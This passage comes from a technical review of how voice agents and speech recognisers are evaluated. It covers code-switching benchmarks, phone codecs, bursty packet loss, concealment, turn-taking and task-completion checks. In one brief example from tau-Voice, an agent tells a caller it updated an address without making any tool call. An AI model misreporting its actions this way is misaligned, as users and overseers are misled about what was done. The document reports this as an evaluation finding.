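| Kinyarwanda | 30.7% | 60.4% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Hausa | 31.8% | 39.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 32.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| Swahili | 34.1% | 39.2% | 36.4% | 39.0% |
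| Akan | 36.7% | 37.4% | 52.8% | 78.8% |
| Luganda | 43.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| Yoruba | 45.5% | 70.3% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| Igbo | 46.9% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Zulu | 49.3% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 62.0% |
| **Average** | **35.9%** | **51.5%** | **55.1%** | **56.5%** |

The best system, Sahara V2.5, averages 35.93% and comes first in nine of the 12 languages. Intron Health makes both Sahara and the benchmark. The Afrikaans and Luganda results are also less certain, because each language has fewer than 400 utterances.

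Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that training aimed at African languages predicts performance better than a model's size or the number of languages it covers. Their results only partly support this, because the fifth system, Sahara V2, was also built for African languages and had the worst average, 59.9%. Some change in the newer version clearly helped, but knowing that a system was trained for African languages isn't enough to tell whether it is a good recogniser.

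The results are also optimistic because the team told every system the main language of each utterance, which a live service often has to detect for itself. However, Whisper's results on Spanish and Arabic suggest that naming the main language can hurt recognition of the embedded English. The published tags could be used to calculate PIER on AfriSwitch and check whether this happens there, but Ashungafac and colleagues haven't done so yet.

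It's also unclear how many of the errors come from switching. The earlier Sahara version had a WER of about 7% on both Swahili and Kinyarwanda in AfriVox-v2, but 43.3% and 56.3% on AfriSwitch. But the two benchmarks contain different speakers, topics and recordings, and podcasts can be hard to transcribe even when speakers use only one language.

### CoSE-E

CoSE-E, from Gupta and colleagues, has 1,212 synthetic utterances about workplace matters such as payroll and broken laptops. Each utterance embeds English in Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. GPT-5 wrote a mixed version of each request, ElevenLabs voices read it aloud, and native speakers checked the results. All eight recognisers had to detect the languages automatically.

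Error rates were far lower than on AfriSwitch. The table shows WER and answer error rate (AER) for six of the systems. Nova-3 doesn't support Mandarin.

| Recogniser | Spanish WER | Spanish AER | French WER | French AER | Mandarin WER | Mandarin AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
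| AssemblyAI | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.2% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Nova-3 | 4.2% | 8.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | – | – |
| Whisper | 16.1% | 7.3% | 43.4% | 11.1% | 149.4% | 51.5% |

Gupta and colleagues highlight Qwen3-Omni, which has the lowest answer error rate for Spanish–English. Their published rates put it level with Nova-3 in fourth place on WER, though they rank it sixth. Its lead on answer errors is small. With 777 questions, its 2.7% error rate is about 21 wrong answers and ElevenLabs' 3.3% is about 26, and the differences between the top four systems aren't statistically significant.

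Qwen3-Omni and Nova-3 have the same WER on Spanish–English speech, but Nova-3 causes about three times as many wrong answers. A team comparing only their WER would have no reason to choose Qwen3-Omni.

Damaged identifiers caused some of the wrong answers. In one French–English request, several systems mangled the computer name "host-2854", and one wrote "hostwin54". The name came through correctly when the whole request was in French or in English. This kind of error is worrying for the farmer because a dose is also a short number that the service can't infer from the rest of the sentence.

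### Why the two benchmarks can't be compared

The lowest WER on AfriSwitch is more than ten times the lowest on CoSE-E, but almost everything about the two tests differs.

| | AfriSwitch | CoSE-E |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix languages | African languages, most with little training data | Four European varieties and Mandarin |
| Speech | People talking in podcasts and videos | Synthetic voices reading generated text |
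| Language setting | Main language given | Automatic detection |
| WER calculation | Errors pooled across utterances | Average of each utterance's WER |
| Lowest WER by language | 24.6–48.2% | 2.2–4.1% |

The language setting probably doesn't explain the gap, since AfriSwitch had the easier one. Synthetic speech alone may not explain it either. Abdoli and colleagues had people speak real mixed-language transcripts in quiet rooms, and ElevenLabs' WER on German–English was 1.8%, compared with 2.7% on CoSE-E. Its WER was much higher on Egyptian Arabic, at 13.1%, and higher still on AfriSwitch. This suggests that the language matters a great deal, but no study has compared natural and synthetic speech in the same African language.

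Synthetic speech differs from conversation in ways that affect recognition. *CS-Dialogue* (2025) compared two Mandarin–English training sets with the same words, one spoken by people in conversation and the other by a synthesiser. On real conversations, the recogniser trained on human speech had a mixed error rate (which counts Chinese characters and English words) of 19.5%, compared with 38.6% for the one trained on synthetic speech. This is evidence about training rather than testing, but it shows that the synthetic speech lacked something important, perhaps the hesitations and changes of rhythm.

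The generated text may also be unrealistic. Human evaluators in *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) found that mixed sentences written by language models don't fully match how bilingual people talk. Every CoSE-E utterance contains a switch, compared with 42% of utterances in SEAME, a collection of Mandarin–English conversations. CoSE-E may therefore be harder than real calls because it mixes languages more, but easier because the audio is clean, the delivery is fluent and there is no phone distortion. ElevenLabs' recogniser may also have an advantage, since it is transcribing the company's own voices.

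### Estimating the cost of switching

Matched pairs can also show how much switching languages raises the error rate. Gupta and colleagues made three versions of each request: mixed, entirely in English and entirely in the other language. They subtracted the error rate of each single-language version from that of the mixed one. They left out Whisper because its translations would have dominated the results.

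Mixing languages significantly raised word error rate (WER) in 38 of 62 comparisons, each of which compared mixed-language requests with the same requests in a single language, for one recogniser and one language pair. It significantly raised answer errors in only eight, all of them comparisons with requests entirely in English rather than in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin.

The measured effect of mixing languages therefore depends on the comparison. For identification numbers in the European pairs, the error rate was 15.8% in mixed requests, 3.8% in English ones and 13.6% in those entirely in the other language. Mixing raised the error rate by 12 points compared with speaking only English, but by about two points compared with speaking only the other language, such as French or Spanish.

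The recognisers were given the correct language for the single-language versions but had to detect it for the mixed ones, so some of the measured loss in accuracy may come from language detection rather than from the switching itself. Running the single-language versions with automatic detection too would separate the two effects.

A team in Kenya could do a similar test with real voices. It would take mixed-language requests from actual calls and ask bilingual speakers to say each one both as the caller did and entirely in Swahili, on the same phone in the same room. Half the speakers should say the Swahili version first, so that practice doesn't favour either version. The team should also add an English version if callers would use it.

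Word error rate (WER) is a poor measure for this test because translation changes the number of words. "Fifteen" is one word in English and three in Swahili, "kumi na tano", so the same mistake can produce different error rates. Checking the saved dose avoids this problem.

Suppose the service saves the right dose for 90% of English requests, 84% of Swahili requests and 78% of requests that mix the two. The success rate for mixed requests is then 12 points below the rate for English, with six points lost to switching languages and six to weaker recognition of Swahili. Asking callers to speak only Swahili could recover at most the six points lost to switching, and only if they know a Swahili word for everything they need to say.

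## Phone codecs, packet loss and delay

Whatever language a farmer speaks, the network carrying her speech can narrow its frequency range, drop pieces of it or deliver it late. Each of these problems needs its own test.

### What a phone codec removes

The standard landline codec, G.711, stores 8,000 eight-bit samples a second, so it loses high frequencies, including much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". It keeps the rest fairly well. Mobile codecs use far less data. Most describe the voice with a few values, such as pitch and loudness, and rebuild it at the other end. A call from a mobile phone to a voice service may pass through both kinds of codec. Converting the audio to 16,000 samples a second for the recogniser doesn't restore what the codecs removed.

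The damage depends on the codec and the language. In the WildASR tests, G.711 barely changed the error rate in English conversations, while an older mobile codec more than doubled it in Korean. A tester can find the source of the damage by comparing error rates on three versions of each recording: the original, a copy reduced to 8,000 samples a second, and a copy that has also gone through the codec. The increase in errors from the original to the reduced copy comes from losing high frequencies, and any further increase comes from compression.

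Voice agents can get amounts wrong over the phone even when they recognize most words correctly. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same G.711 recordings to three agents that negotiate freight prices. Two were cascades built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, and the third used GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI.

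| Agent | WER | Errors on amounts of money |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| LiveKit | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-Live | 1.5% | 2.9% |

In one line, the speaker says "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The cascades' transcripts usually lost the "five hundred", and their agents kept negotiating from 18,000. The study has no wideband version of the audio for comparison, so it can't show how much of this is due to the codec. Another limitation is that one person recorded all the lines.

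### Dropped, stalled or delivered whole

A live call sends audio in packets, typically of 20 milliseconds each. If one goes missing, the receiver normally continues without it, because a replacement would arrive too late to be useful. Packets also take varying amounts of time to arrive, which is called jitter. To smooth this out, the receiver briefly holds incoming audio in a jitter buffer. A packet that arrives after its playback time is effectively lost. A longer buffer reduces these losses but adds delay to the conversation.

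Other apps send live audio over a connection that resends missing data, such as a WebSocket. No words are lost, but later audio has to wait until the missing data arrives. The service receives nothing for a second and then a second's worth of speech at once. To test this, the tester should pause the stream and then release the backlog without deleting any audio.

Voice notes arrive whole or not at all, so testers should interrupt the upload and check that the note arrives once and that the service doesn't carry out the request twice if the phone resends it.

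How bad a connection sounds to people is a poor guide to how well a recogniser will cope with it. In a simulation by Meng and Li (2026), in *Sema*, 200 milliseconds of jitter cut a listening-quality score from 4.3 to 2.6 but raised WER only from 2.7% to 3.2%. People need speech to arrive smoothly, whereas software can wait for late audio and process it in order. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested people and recognisers on radio and mobile codecs with bursts of bit errors, and found that people generally understood more of this corrupted audio. Whisper did better on an emergency-radio codec when the bursts were short and on a wideband mobile codec when they were longer.

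### Losses that come in bursts

Packets are often lost several at a time, for example when a phone moves behind a building. A test that drops each packet independently at random doesn't reproduce these bursts. *MRMAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether audio models can recognise damaged sound, simulates them with a normal state, in which packets arrive, and a loss state, in which they don't. After each packet, a connection in the normal state stays there with probability pN, and a connection in the loss state stays there with probability pL.

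Over a long call, the connection enters the loss state as often as it leaves it:

share of packets received × (1 − pN) = share of packets lost × (1 − pL)

The two shares add up to 1, which gives the loss rate:

loss rate = (1 − pN) / ((1 − pN) + (1 − pL))

A burst ends after each lost packet with probability 1 − pL, so its average length is:

mean burst = 1 / (1 − pL)

Suppose a tester wants 5% loss in bursts that average three 20-millisecond packets. A mean of three requires a pL of 2/3, and the loss-rate formula then gives a pN of 0.982. On average, 57 packets arrive and then three are lost, so the farmer's speech has a gap about every 1.2 seconds.

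For scattered loss at the same rate, each packet has a 5% chance of being lost, whether or not the previous packet was lost, so pL is 0.05 and pN is 0.95.

| | In bursts | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Lost packets per minute | 150 | 150 |
| Gaps per minute | 50 | 143 |
| Average gap | 60 ms | 21 ms |
| Gaps of at least 100 ms | 10 a minute | One in 19 hours |

If two connections each lose 5% of their packets, but only one loses them in bursts, only the bursty connection regularly produces gaps long enough to remove a speech sound, such as the end of "fifteen". A test report should therefore give the burst length as well as the loss rate.

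The effect of packet loss on a short reply depends a lot on chance. With these bursts, about one in six two-second answers loses no audio, while others lose the number. Every system in a comparison should therefore get the same loss pattern on the same recording. The tester should also make some versions in which the gap falls on the dose, and record how much audio each reply actually lost.

The two-state model rarely produces long gaps. With an average burst of three packets, a gap of half a second or more occurs only about once in five or six hours of audio. Real connections can fail for longer than half a second, so a tester should also replay recorded loss patterns or insert long gaps.

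### Why a smooth repair can mislead

When a packet is missing, the receiver's software usually tries to hide the gap. In *INTERSPEECH 2022 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Challenge*, Diener, Sootla and colleagues (2022) describe the classic method, in which the decoder assumes the voice keeps changing as it did before the gap, then gradually fades to soft background noise. This can bridge a short gap in the middle of a vowel, but it can't supply a consonant that begins during the gap. They also cite a finding that, with mobile codecs, losing any packet during a voiced sound damages almost all of that sound. Cutting silent holes into a finished recording doesn't reproduce this effect, so a more realistic test encodes the speech, drops packets and lets the real decoder fill the gaps.

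The challenge invited teams to use neural networks to better repair audio with lost packets. The organisers took loss patterns from Microsoft Teams calls, with gaps of up to one second, and applied them to podcast recordings. Listeners rated each repaired clip against the original from 3 (much better) to −3 (much worse), and Microsoft's speech recogniser transcribed the repaired clips.

| Audio | Listener rating | Word errors |
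|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3% |
| First place | −0.55 | 12% |
| Second place | −0.64 | 12% |
| Sixth place | −1.04 | 17% |
| Silence in the gaps | −1.23 | 14% |

Packet loss added 11 points to the error rate, and the winning system recovered only two of them. Listeners preferred the sixth-placed system's output to audio with silent gaps, but the recogniser made more errors on that output than on the audio with silent gaps. Another entry, which broke the rules by using too much of the audio after each gap, had the best listener rating, −0.28. Its error rate was 14.6%, no better than leaving the gaps silent.

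When software fills in a missing packet, the result can sound natural but contain the wrong speech sound. If a packet is missing from "fifteen" and the software extends the sound before it, the word may sound closer to "fifty". A silent gap at least shows that something is missing, and a good recogniser can sometimes work out the word from the rest of the sentence.

### Repairing speech for the recogniser

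In *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network*, Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2024) trained a small repair network to reduce Whisper's errors rather than to make speech sound better to listeners. The network fills gaps in the spectrogram, the picture of frequencies over time that Whisper takes as input. The team trained it both to match the undamaged spectrogram and to help Whisper choose the right words. They left Whisper itself unchanged, which protected its accuracy in other languages. When they instead trained Whisper directly on damaged English, its WER on undamaged Spanish rose from 10.3% to 89.5%.

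They tested the network in four languages at loss rates up to 60%. The table shows WER in French, which had the highest error rates with the large model. Without the network, Whisper received silence in the gaps.

| Audio lost | Base Whisper | Base with network | Large Whisper | Large with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.7% | 26.3% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 29.1% | 27.7% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 33.8% | 29.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
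| 20% | 48.6% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 38.3% | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 104.9% | 41.5% | 27.5% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 126.7% | 49.6% | 48.3% | 15.5% |
| 60% | 124.6% | 61.2% | 71.7% | 20.6% |

At 5% packet loss, large Whisper loses little accuracy, but the base version is already clearly worse. The network helps a lot under heavy loss, but Dissen and colleagues overstate its benefit when they write that it helps at every loss rate above zero. At 5%, it made the large model slightly worse in all four languages, and at 10% it helped only in French.

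All four languages have plenty of training data. In a language with little training data, even a large recogniser may be as fragile as base Whisper is in French, because it has learned less of the language from which to infer missing speech.

The same study tested both Whisper models on the recordings from the 2022 challenge. An ordinary concealment model lowered base Whisper's WER from 24.0% to 20.4% but raised large Whisper's from 15.4% to 16.2%. The adaptation network lowered both, to 18.1% for base and 14.2% for large. A team that upgrades its recogniser should therefore check whether its old concealment software still helps.

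### Longer gaps and newer repairs

*UniPASE* (2026) describes a newer model that restores damaged speech, including speech with missing packets. The paper tests the model on recordings from a 2024 successor to the concealment challenge, grouped by the longest gap in each recording.

| Longest gap | WER, unrepaired | WER, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12 seconds | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 0.12–0.5 seconds | 16.2% | 11.1% |
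| 0.5–1 second | 27.3% | 18.6% |
| 1–3 seconds | 32.8% | 28.3% |

WER was 8.3% on the undamaged recordings, so short gaps raised it only slightly, and repairing them barely lowered it. The repair helped most with gaps of up to a second. Longer gaps remove whole words, and any words a model fills in are guesses.

The share of lost audio was less informative. Unrepaired recordings with 20–30% loss had a WER of 18.1%, and those with 30–40% loss had 18.3%. The two groups contain different recordings, so the comparison isn't clean, but it supports reporting the longest gap alongside the loss rate.

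Another restoration model in the comparison, LLaSE-G1, hid the gaps better according to an automatic score, which rose from 2.5 to 3.3 out of 5, but it also raised WER from 18.1% to 31.5%. *UniPASE* avoided this problem on average, but it needs the complete recording, so it can't repair a call as it happens.

A repair model might also replace a missing "fifteen" with a clear "fifty", and neither the recogniser nor a person checking the repaired audio would detect the error. The service should therefore record which stretches the software filled in, so that the agent can tell when to ask again.

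### Sending speech more than once

With redundancy, the phone puts a low-quality copy of each packet's speech into a later packet. If the original is lost, the receiver uses the copy. This is safer than guessing the missing speech because it recovers what the speaker said.

If 5% of packets are lost independently, the original speech and a copy in the next packet are both lost only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). With the three-packet bursts, the packet after a lost one has a 66.7% chance of being lost too, so 3.3% of the speech is still lost. Putting the copy five packets later reduces that to about 0.8%, but the receiver may have to wait an extra tenth of a second for it. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) found that duplicating messages between robots also helped much less when losses came in bursts.

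Copies also use more data on a connection that may already be overloaded. *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (Tian, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that duplicates only the most important parts of the speech to save data. It also swaps pieces between neighbouring packets, so that one lost packet doesn't remove everything from the same moment, and a speech model predicts whatever is still missing. At 30% scattered loss, WER was about 15%, compared with 29% for the common internet codec Opus with its built-in redundancy. However, the processing adds nearly half a second of delay, and the team didn't measure WER when packets were lost in bursts.

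*Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks* (2025) describes a useful test for such methods. It keeps average packet loss at 10% while making the bursts of loss longer, and reports the 10th-percentile sound quality. A voice team could run the same test but measure missed doses instead of sound quality.

Sending less data might also help on a weak connection. Meng and Li simulated a phone that converts speech into compact codes before sending it. Three seconds of speech took 188 bytes instead of 12,000, and WER rose from 2.7% to 4.1%. The test used clear English read aloud. A cheap phone may not run the conversion software well, and an ordinary phone call can't use this method.

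### When a gap looks like the end of a turn

Packet loss can ruin a conversation even if the recogniser handles it well. If a farmer says "mix fif–" and the connection drops for half a second, voice activity detection may mistake the gap for the end of her turn, causing the agent to respond to half a sentence.

Jiang, Fu and Zhu (2026), in *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice*, measured how often a voice agent falsely interrupts a speaker when packets are lost. They replayed loss patterns from Teams calls through a web browser's normal live-audio system, which filled the gaps, and passed the result to OpenAI's voice service. They counted a false interruption whenever the agent started to reply before the speaker had finished.

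| Silence required before a reply | Recordings with a false interruption | Median reply delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 46.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| 3.2 seconds | 0% | 4.02 seconds |
| Adjusted to the connection | 0.9% | 1.83 seconds |

The adjustable version monitors how much of the recent audio was filled in to conceal lost packets. When the connection is bad, the language model can hold back its reply, lengthen the required silence or ask the user to repeat what was lost. If the user continues speaking, the system cancels the pending reply and treats the two pieces as one turn. Turns in which the language model changes a setting take 0.8 seconds longer on average.

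Jiang and colleagues don't report results for the same recordings without packet loss, which would show how much of the 46% is due to the network. Some of it may not be, because speakers also naturally pause for more than half a second. The improvement from adjusting the wait is still large, since all three versions were tested on the same recordings with the same gaps.

Volunteers also planned trips with the system. When one volunteer's connection deteriorated, the standard agent kept interrupting with phrases such as "please go on", and these fragments became part of the conversation it was working from. Another volunteer hung up during a long delay and called back. The standard agent had kept nothing from the first call, while the new system resumed where the conversation had stopped. A test for callers with a weak signal should include a call that drops after the farmer gives the dose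 but before she confirms it. When she calls back, the service should correctly identify what it has and hasn't saved.

### Reply delay and talking over each other

Suppose the network takes a quarter of a second in each direction, and the agent needs 2.5 seconds to answer. The farmer hears nothing for three seconds. If she says "hello?" after 2.8 seconds, the agent has already started speaking, but she can't hear it yet. Her "hello?" interrupts the agent and may cut off the dose it was reading back.

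Waits of this length are normal. The three freight agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested took a median of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to give a real answer, and the slowest 5% of answers took more than 4.5 seconds. Looking up or saving information added about a second with every agent. None of the audio crossed a real phone network, which would have added more delay.

The agents' own measurements understated the delay. LiveKit reported a median of 2.4 seconds when the listener waited 3.1, because it left out the audio's travel time. GPT-Live's timestamps gave a processing time of 0.8 seconds, but the listener waited 2.4. The delay therefore has to be measured at the caller's end, from her last sound to the first sound of the answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues checked their measuring program against a simulated agent with a known delay, a sensible precaution for any team.

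They also tested whether an agent keeps talking, as it normally should, when the caller murmurs "uh-huh" or "ok". Pipecat stopped in 26 of 28 cases and LiveKit in 21 of 22. GPT-Live stopped in 20 of 29, but it also paused in 13 of 29 control cases in which the caller was silent, so many of its stops may have had another cause.

The agents sometimes mistook these murmurs for agreement to a deal. In one call, Pipecat's agent had only begun its offer when the caller said "ok", and it registered an agreement at a price the caller hadn't heard. Its conversation log contained the full offer, including a closing question, so the "ok" looked like an answer to that question. This happened in three of 15 calls with Pipecat, two of 15 with LiveKit and none with GPT-Live. The numbers are too small to rank the agents, but the fault is serious. A farmer who says "mm-hmm" while the agent is still reading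 out "fifty millilitres" hasn't approved the dose. The service should accept a confirmation only after the caller's phone has had time to play the full number.

### Choosing realistic levels

The loss patterns in these studies are a weak guide to rural phone lines because they come from Teams calls. They also don't show how often Teams calls lose packets, because the organisers of the 2022 challenge selected ten-second stretches with at least one lost packet, then balanced them across levels of loss.

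A team will usually have to measure its own network. For calls inside an app, the software can log lost packets, the length of each gap, jitter and round-trip time. Ordinary phone calls are harder to measure because the mobile network may already have concealed losses between the phone and the mast before the call reaches the service, so the server may log no loss on a call full of gaps. Field staff can find these gaps by calling from the places where users live, playing a known recording into the phone and comparing the received audio with the original. They should repeat the calls at busy and quiet times and use the common handsets and mobile operators.

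Delay also depends on how the local mast connects to the rest of the network. If it uses a geostationary satellite, the signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to the satellite and back down, which takes roughly 0.24 seconds. Each question and its reply both make this trip, so the farmer waits almost half a second longer, on top of any other delay.

Until a team has measurements, it could test packet loss of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% in three-packet bursts; single gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds; and added delays of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 seconds each way. These levels were chosen to cover mild and severe problems and are not estimates of what callers in any country experience.

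It is hard to find a figure for how much packet loss alone reduces task completion. *τ-Voice* drops about 2% of the audio, but only together with background noise and muffling, so it can't isolate the effect of loss. *EVA-Bench* (2026) measures completion with accents, noise and both combined. Jiang and colleagues isolate the network problem more closely than either, but they count interruptions, not completed tasks.

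A team can fill this gap by running matched calls with and without packet loss and checking which dose the service saved in each. The loss, like pump noise, should continue throughout the call, and it should affect the agent's voice too. If the service has saved the wrong dose, "fifty", and the network drops that word from the reply, the farmer won't hear the mistake and can't correct it.

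## Whether the task gets done

A farmer may hang up after a bad call believing that the service saved a dose of "fifteen" when it saved "fifty". Asking her how the call went won't reveal the mistake, so the tester has to check the dose in the record that the call was meant to change.

### Checking the record

Task completion is the share of calls that reach the requested result, as shown by that record. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that some benchmarks check only for a plausible answer or a correct tool call, and that even a correct tool call doesn't guarantee the right final state. In one failed call in *τ-Voice*, a benchmark of simulated customer service calls, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. Callers can miss such failures. In the VAmoS Energy test, more than half of the calls that the simulated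 caller thought were successful had failed.

*EVA-Bench*, a benchmark of business calls, automatically checks whether the task was done. Each scenario has its own small starting database and an expected final version. After the call, software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole database and compares it with the hash of the expected version. Any wrong, missing or extra change makes the hashes differ, and the call counts as a failure.

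Exact comparison works well for doses and dates but not for names, which can have several correct spellings. In their tests of FormBharo, Dalmia and colleagues compare numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers exactly, but use a language model to check whether "Laxmi" and "Lakshmi" are the same name.

The record also can't show whether the agent succeeded if the caller only wants information. When a farmer asks what is eating her cotton, the database stays the same whatever the agent answers. A *τ-Voice* call therefore passes only if the database is correct at the end and the agent has told the caller what the task requires, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page.

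Some tasks may reward an agent for doing little. In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on the *τ-Voice* tasks. One of them, Qwen Audio Agent, solved none of the hardest tasks, which require a change such as rebooking a flight, but it passed 23 of the 50 airline tasks. In most of those 23, the right outcome was probably to leave the booking unchanged. Testers should report results separately for tasks that require a change, or an agent that does little will look better than it is.

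### Reaching the goal without a violation

A call can go wrong even when the final record is correct. Suppose the service saves a dose as "fifty" and texts it to the neighbour. When the farmer objects, the service corrects the record to "fifteen", but the neighbour still has the wrong dose.

Ivry and colleagues deal with this in TRACE, their procedure for matched tests, by scoring each call in three ways:

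- **Goal attainment:** the call reaches the requested result within its limits on time and turns.
- **Violation:** the agent does something prohibited at any point, even if it later undoes it.
- **Task success:** the call attains the goal with no violation.

The scoring example uses invented results for ten recordings of a request to send a parcel to number fifteen. Each recording has a copy in which silence replaces the number. The agent must not place a wrong order or guess the number.

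| Hypothetical result | Original audio | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal attained | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Violation | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Task success | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With the original audio, one call includes a wrong order that the agent cancels and replaces. With the number removed, the agent asks for it in eight calls. Six users supply it and two refuse to continue. In the other two calls, the agent guesses "fifteen" and happens to be right. Completion, judged only by the final orders, falls from 100% to 80%, while task success falls from 90% to 60%.

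A real test would need many more recordings. Suppose three recordings succeed only with the original audio and none succeeds only with the number removed. Even if removing the number had no effect, three changed results would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

Before it runs the test, the team has to decide what the agent must not do. For the spray request, the agent shouldn't save a dose that the farmer hasn't given, or send one to the neighbour before she has confirmed it. Acting too early is a realistic risk. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026, cited by Ivry and colleagues) tested agents on recordings of real people hesitating and correcting themselves. An agent that makes its tool call too soon can keep an old destination after the speaker has changed it.

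Other violations can't be detected from the final state of the database. If an agent reads out a customer's balance before checking who is calling, the database is the same as if it had checked first. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) therefore gives its judge the conversation, the tool calls and their results, so the judge can check the order of events and whether the agent did what it said.

*EVA-Bench* adds two checks to its database comparison. A language model judges whether the agent kept to the policy, the tool results and what the user said. An audio model checks whether the agent spoke codes, dates and amounts correctly. A call passes on accuracy only if the database record is correct and both scores are high enough. These are the results for four of the 12 systems, with clean audio and five attempts at each scenario.

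| System | Correct record | Passed all accuracy checks | Estimated chance of passing five times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 28.3% |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and ElevenLabs voice | 73.6% | 49.0% | 26.9% |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 voice | 60.9% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 47.3% | 29.2% | 13.2% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 leaves the right record 13 percentage points more often than the system built on GPT-5.4, but it has no lead once the other checks are included. The last column matters to people who use a service repeatedly. A system that passes about half of all calls doesn't pass the same half every time, so a request that worked last week may fail today.

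### What noise, accents and interruptions cost

*τ-Voice* has 278 English tasks: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms. A language model plays the caller, and a speech synthesiser turns its text into speech. In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, though the audio still goes through a landline codec. The realistic condition adds varied accents, noise and livelier conversation.

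The developers tested three voice models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026. The models completed 31–51% of tasks in clean audio and 26–38% in realistic audio. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text.

GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54% of the tasks, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean audio. Speech alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents, and much of GPT-5's advantage may come from reasoning before it answers.

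To separate the causes, the developers added one kind of difficulty at a time to the retail tasks.

| Retail condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and signal damage | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

The noise condition includes background sound, sudden noises, muffling and about 2% lost audio, yet it reduces task completion the least on average. The turn-taking condition includes interruptions, coughs, murmurs such as "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else.

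The agents differed widely, which the averages don't show. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by one point. Interruptions and asides were the biggest problem for Google's agent, but xAI's score rose by four points when the developers added them. That rise is only about five tasks and is probably chance. Pooling a second run with the first lowered the highest clean score from 71% to 68%, so a difference of a few points between single runs means little.

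The accent figures need care because the accents are synthetic. *EVA-Bench* also points out that *τ-Voice* changes the caller's personality along with the accent, so part of xAI's loss could come from how the callers behave. Google's agent lost very little with the same callers, so at least one voice model can cope with them.

Two people also went through 91 failed calls to find the first serious error in each. The calls came from tasks that text models could do but most voice agents couldn't, even in clean audio, and from tasks that most voice agents could do only in clean audio.

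| First serious error | Failures in clean audio | Failures only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent stopped responding or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

The largest obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then they couldn't do anything else. A farm service could avoid this step by recognising the caller's number, but if a household shares a phone, it would still have to ask who is speaking.

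A real caller might do worse than the simulated one, which has a perfect memory, is more patient than most people, and never mishears a reply because it reads the agent's words as text.

### Newer scores

The best voice agent's score has since risen from 30% with a model from August 2025 to 67% with one from April 2026, according to a post by Sierra, the company behind *τ-Voice*. The biggest jump, 29 points in about two months, came when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts. This supports the idea that thinking time explained much of the gap between voice and text agents.

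Wang and colleagues list their own scores alongside those from the public leaderboard in October 2026. The older models' scores match those in the realistic condition, so the other scores presumably come from that condition too. Each score is an average across the three subject areas.

| System | Task completion |
|---|---|
| GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% |
| Jarvis-Audio | 69.2% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% |
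| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus Realtime | 53.7% |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | 42.4% |
| Cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-4.1 | 31.2% |

The top system is now within about three points of GPT-5's text score. Its voice model can hand reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*.

The software that coordinates the parts of such a system can greatly affect how many tasks get done. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen Audio Agent with their own coordinating software and kept the same speech and background models, the number of tasks solved rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. With two other speech models the gain was much smaller, from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33, so better coordination isn't enough for every combination of models.

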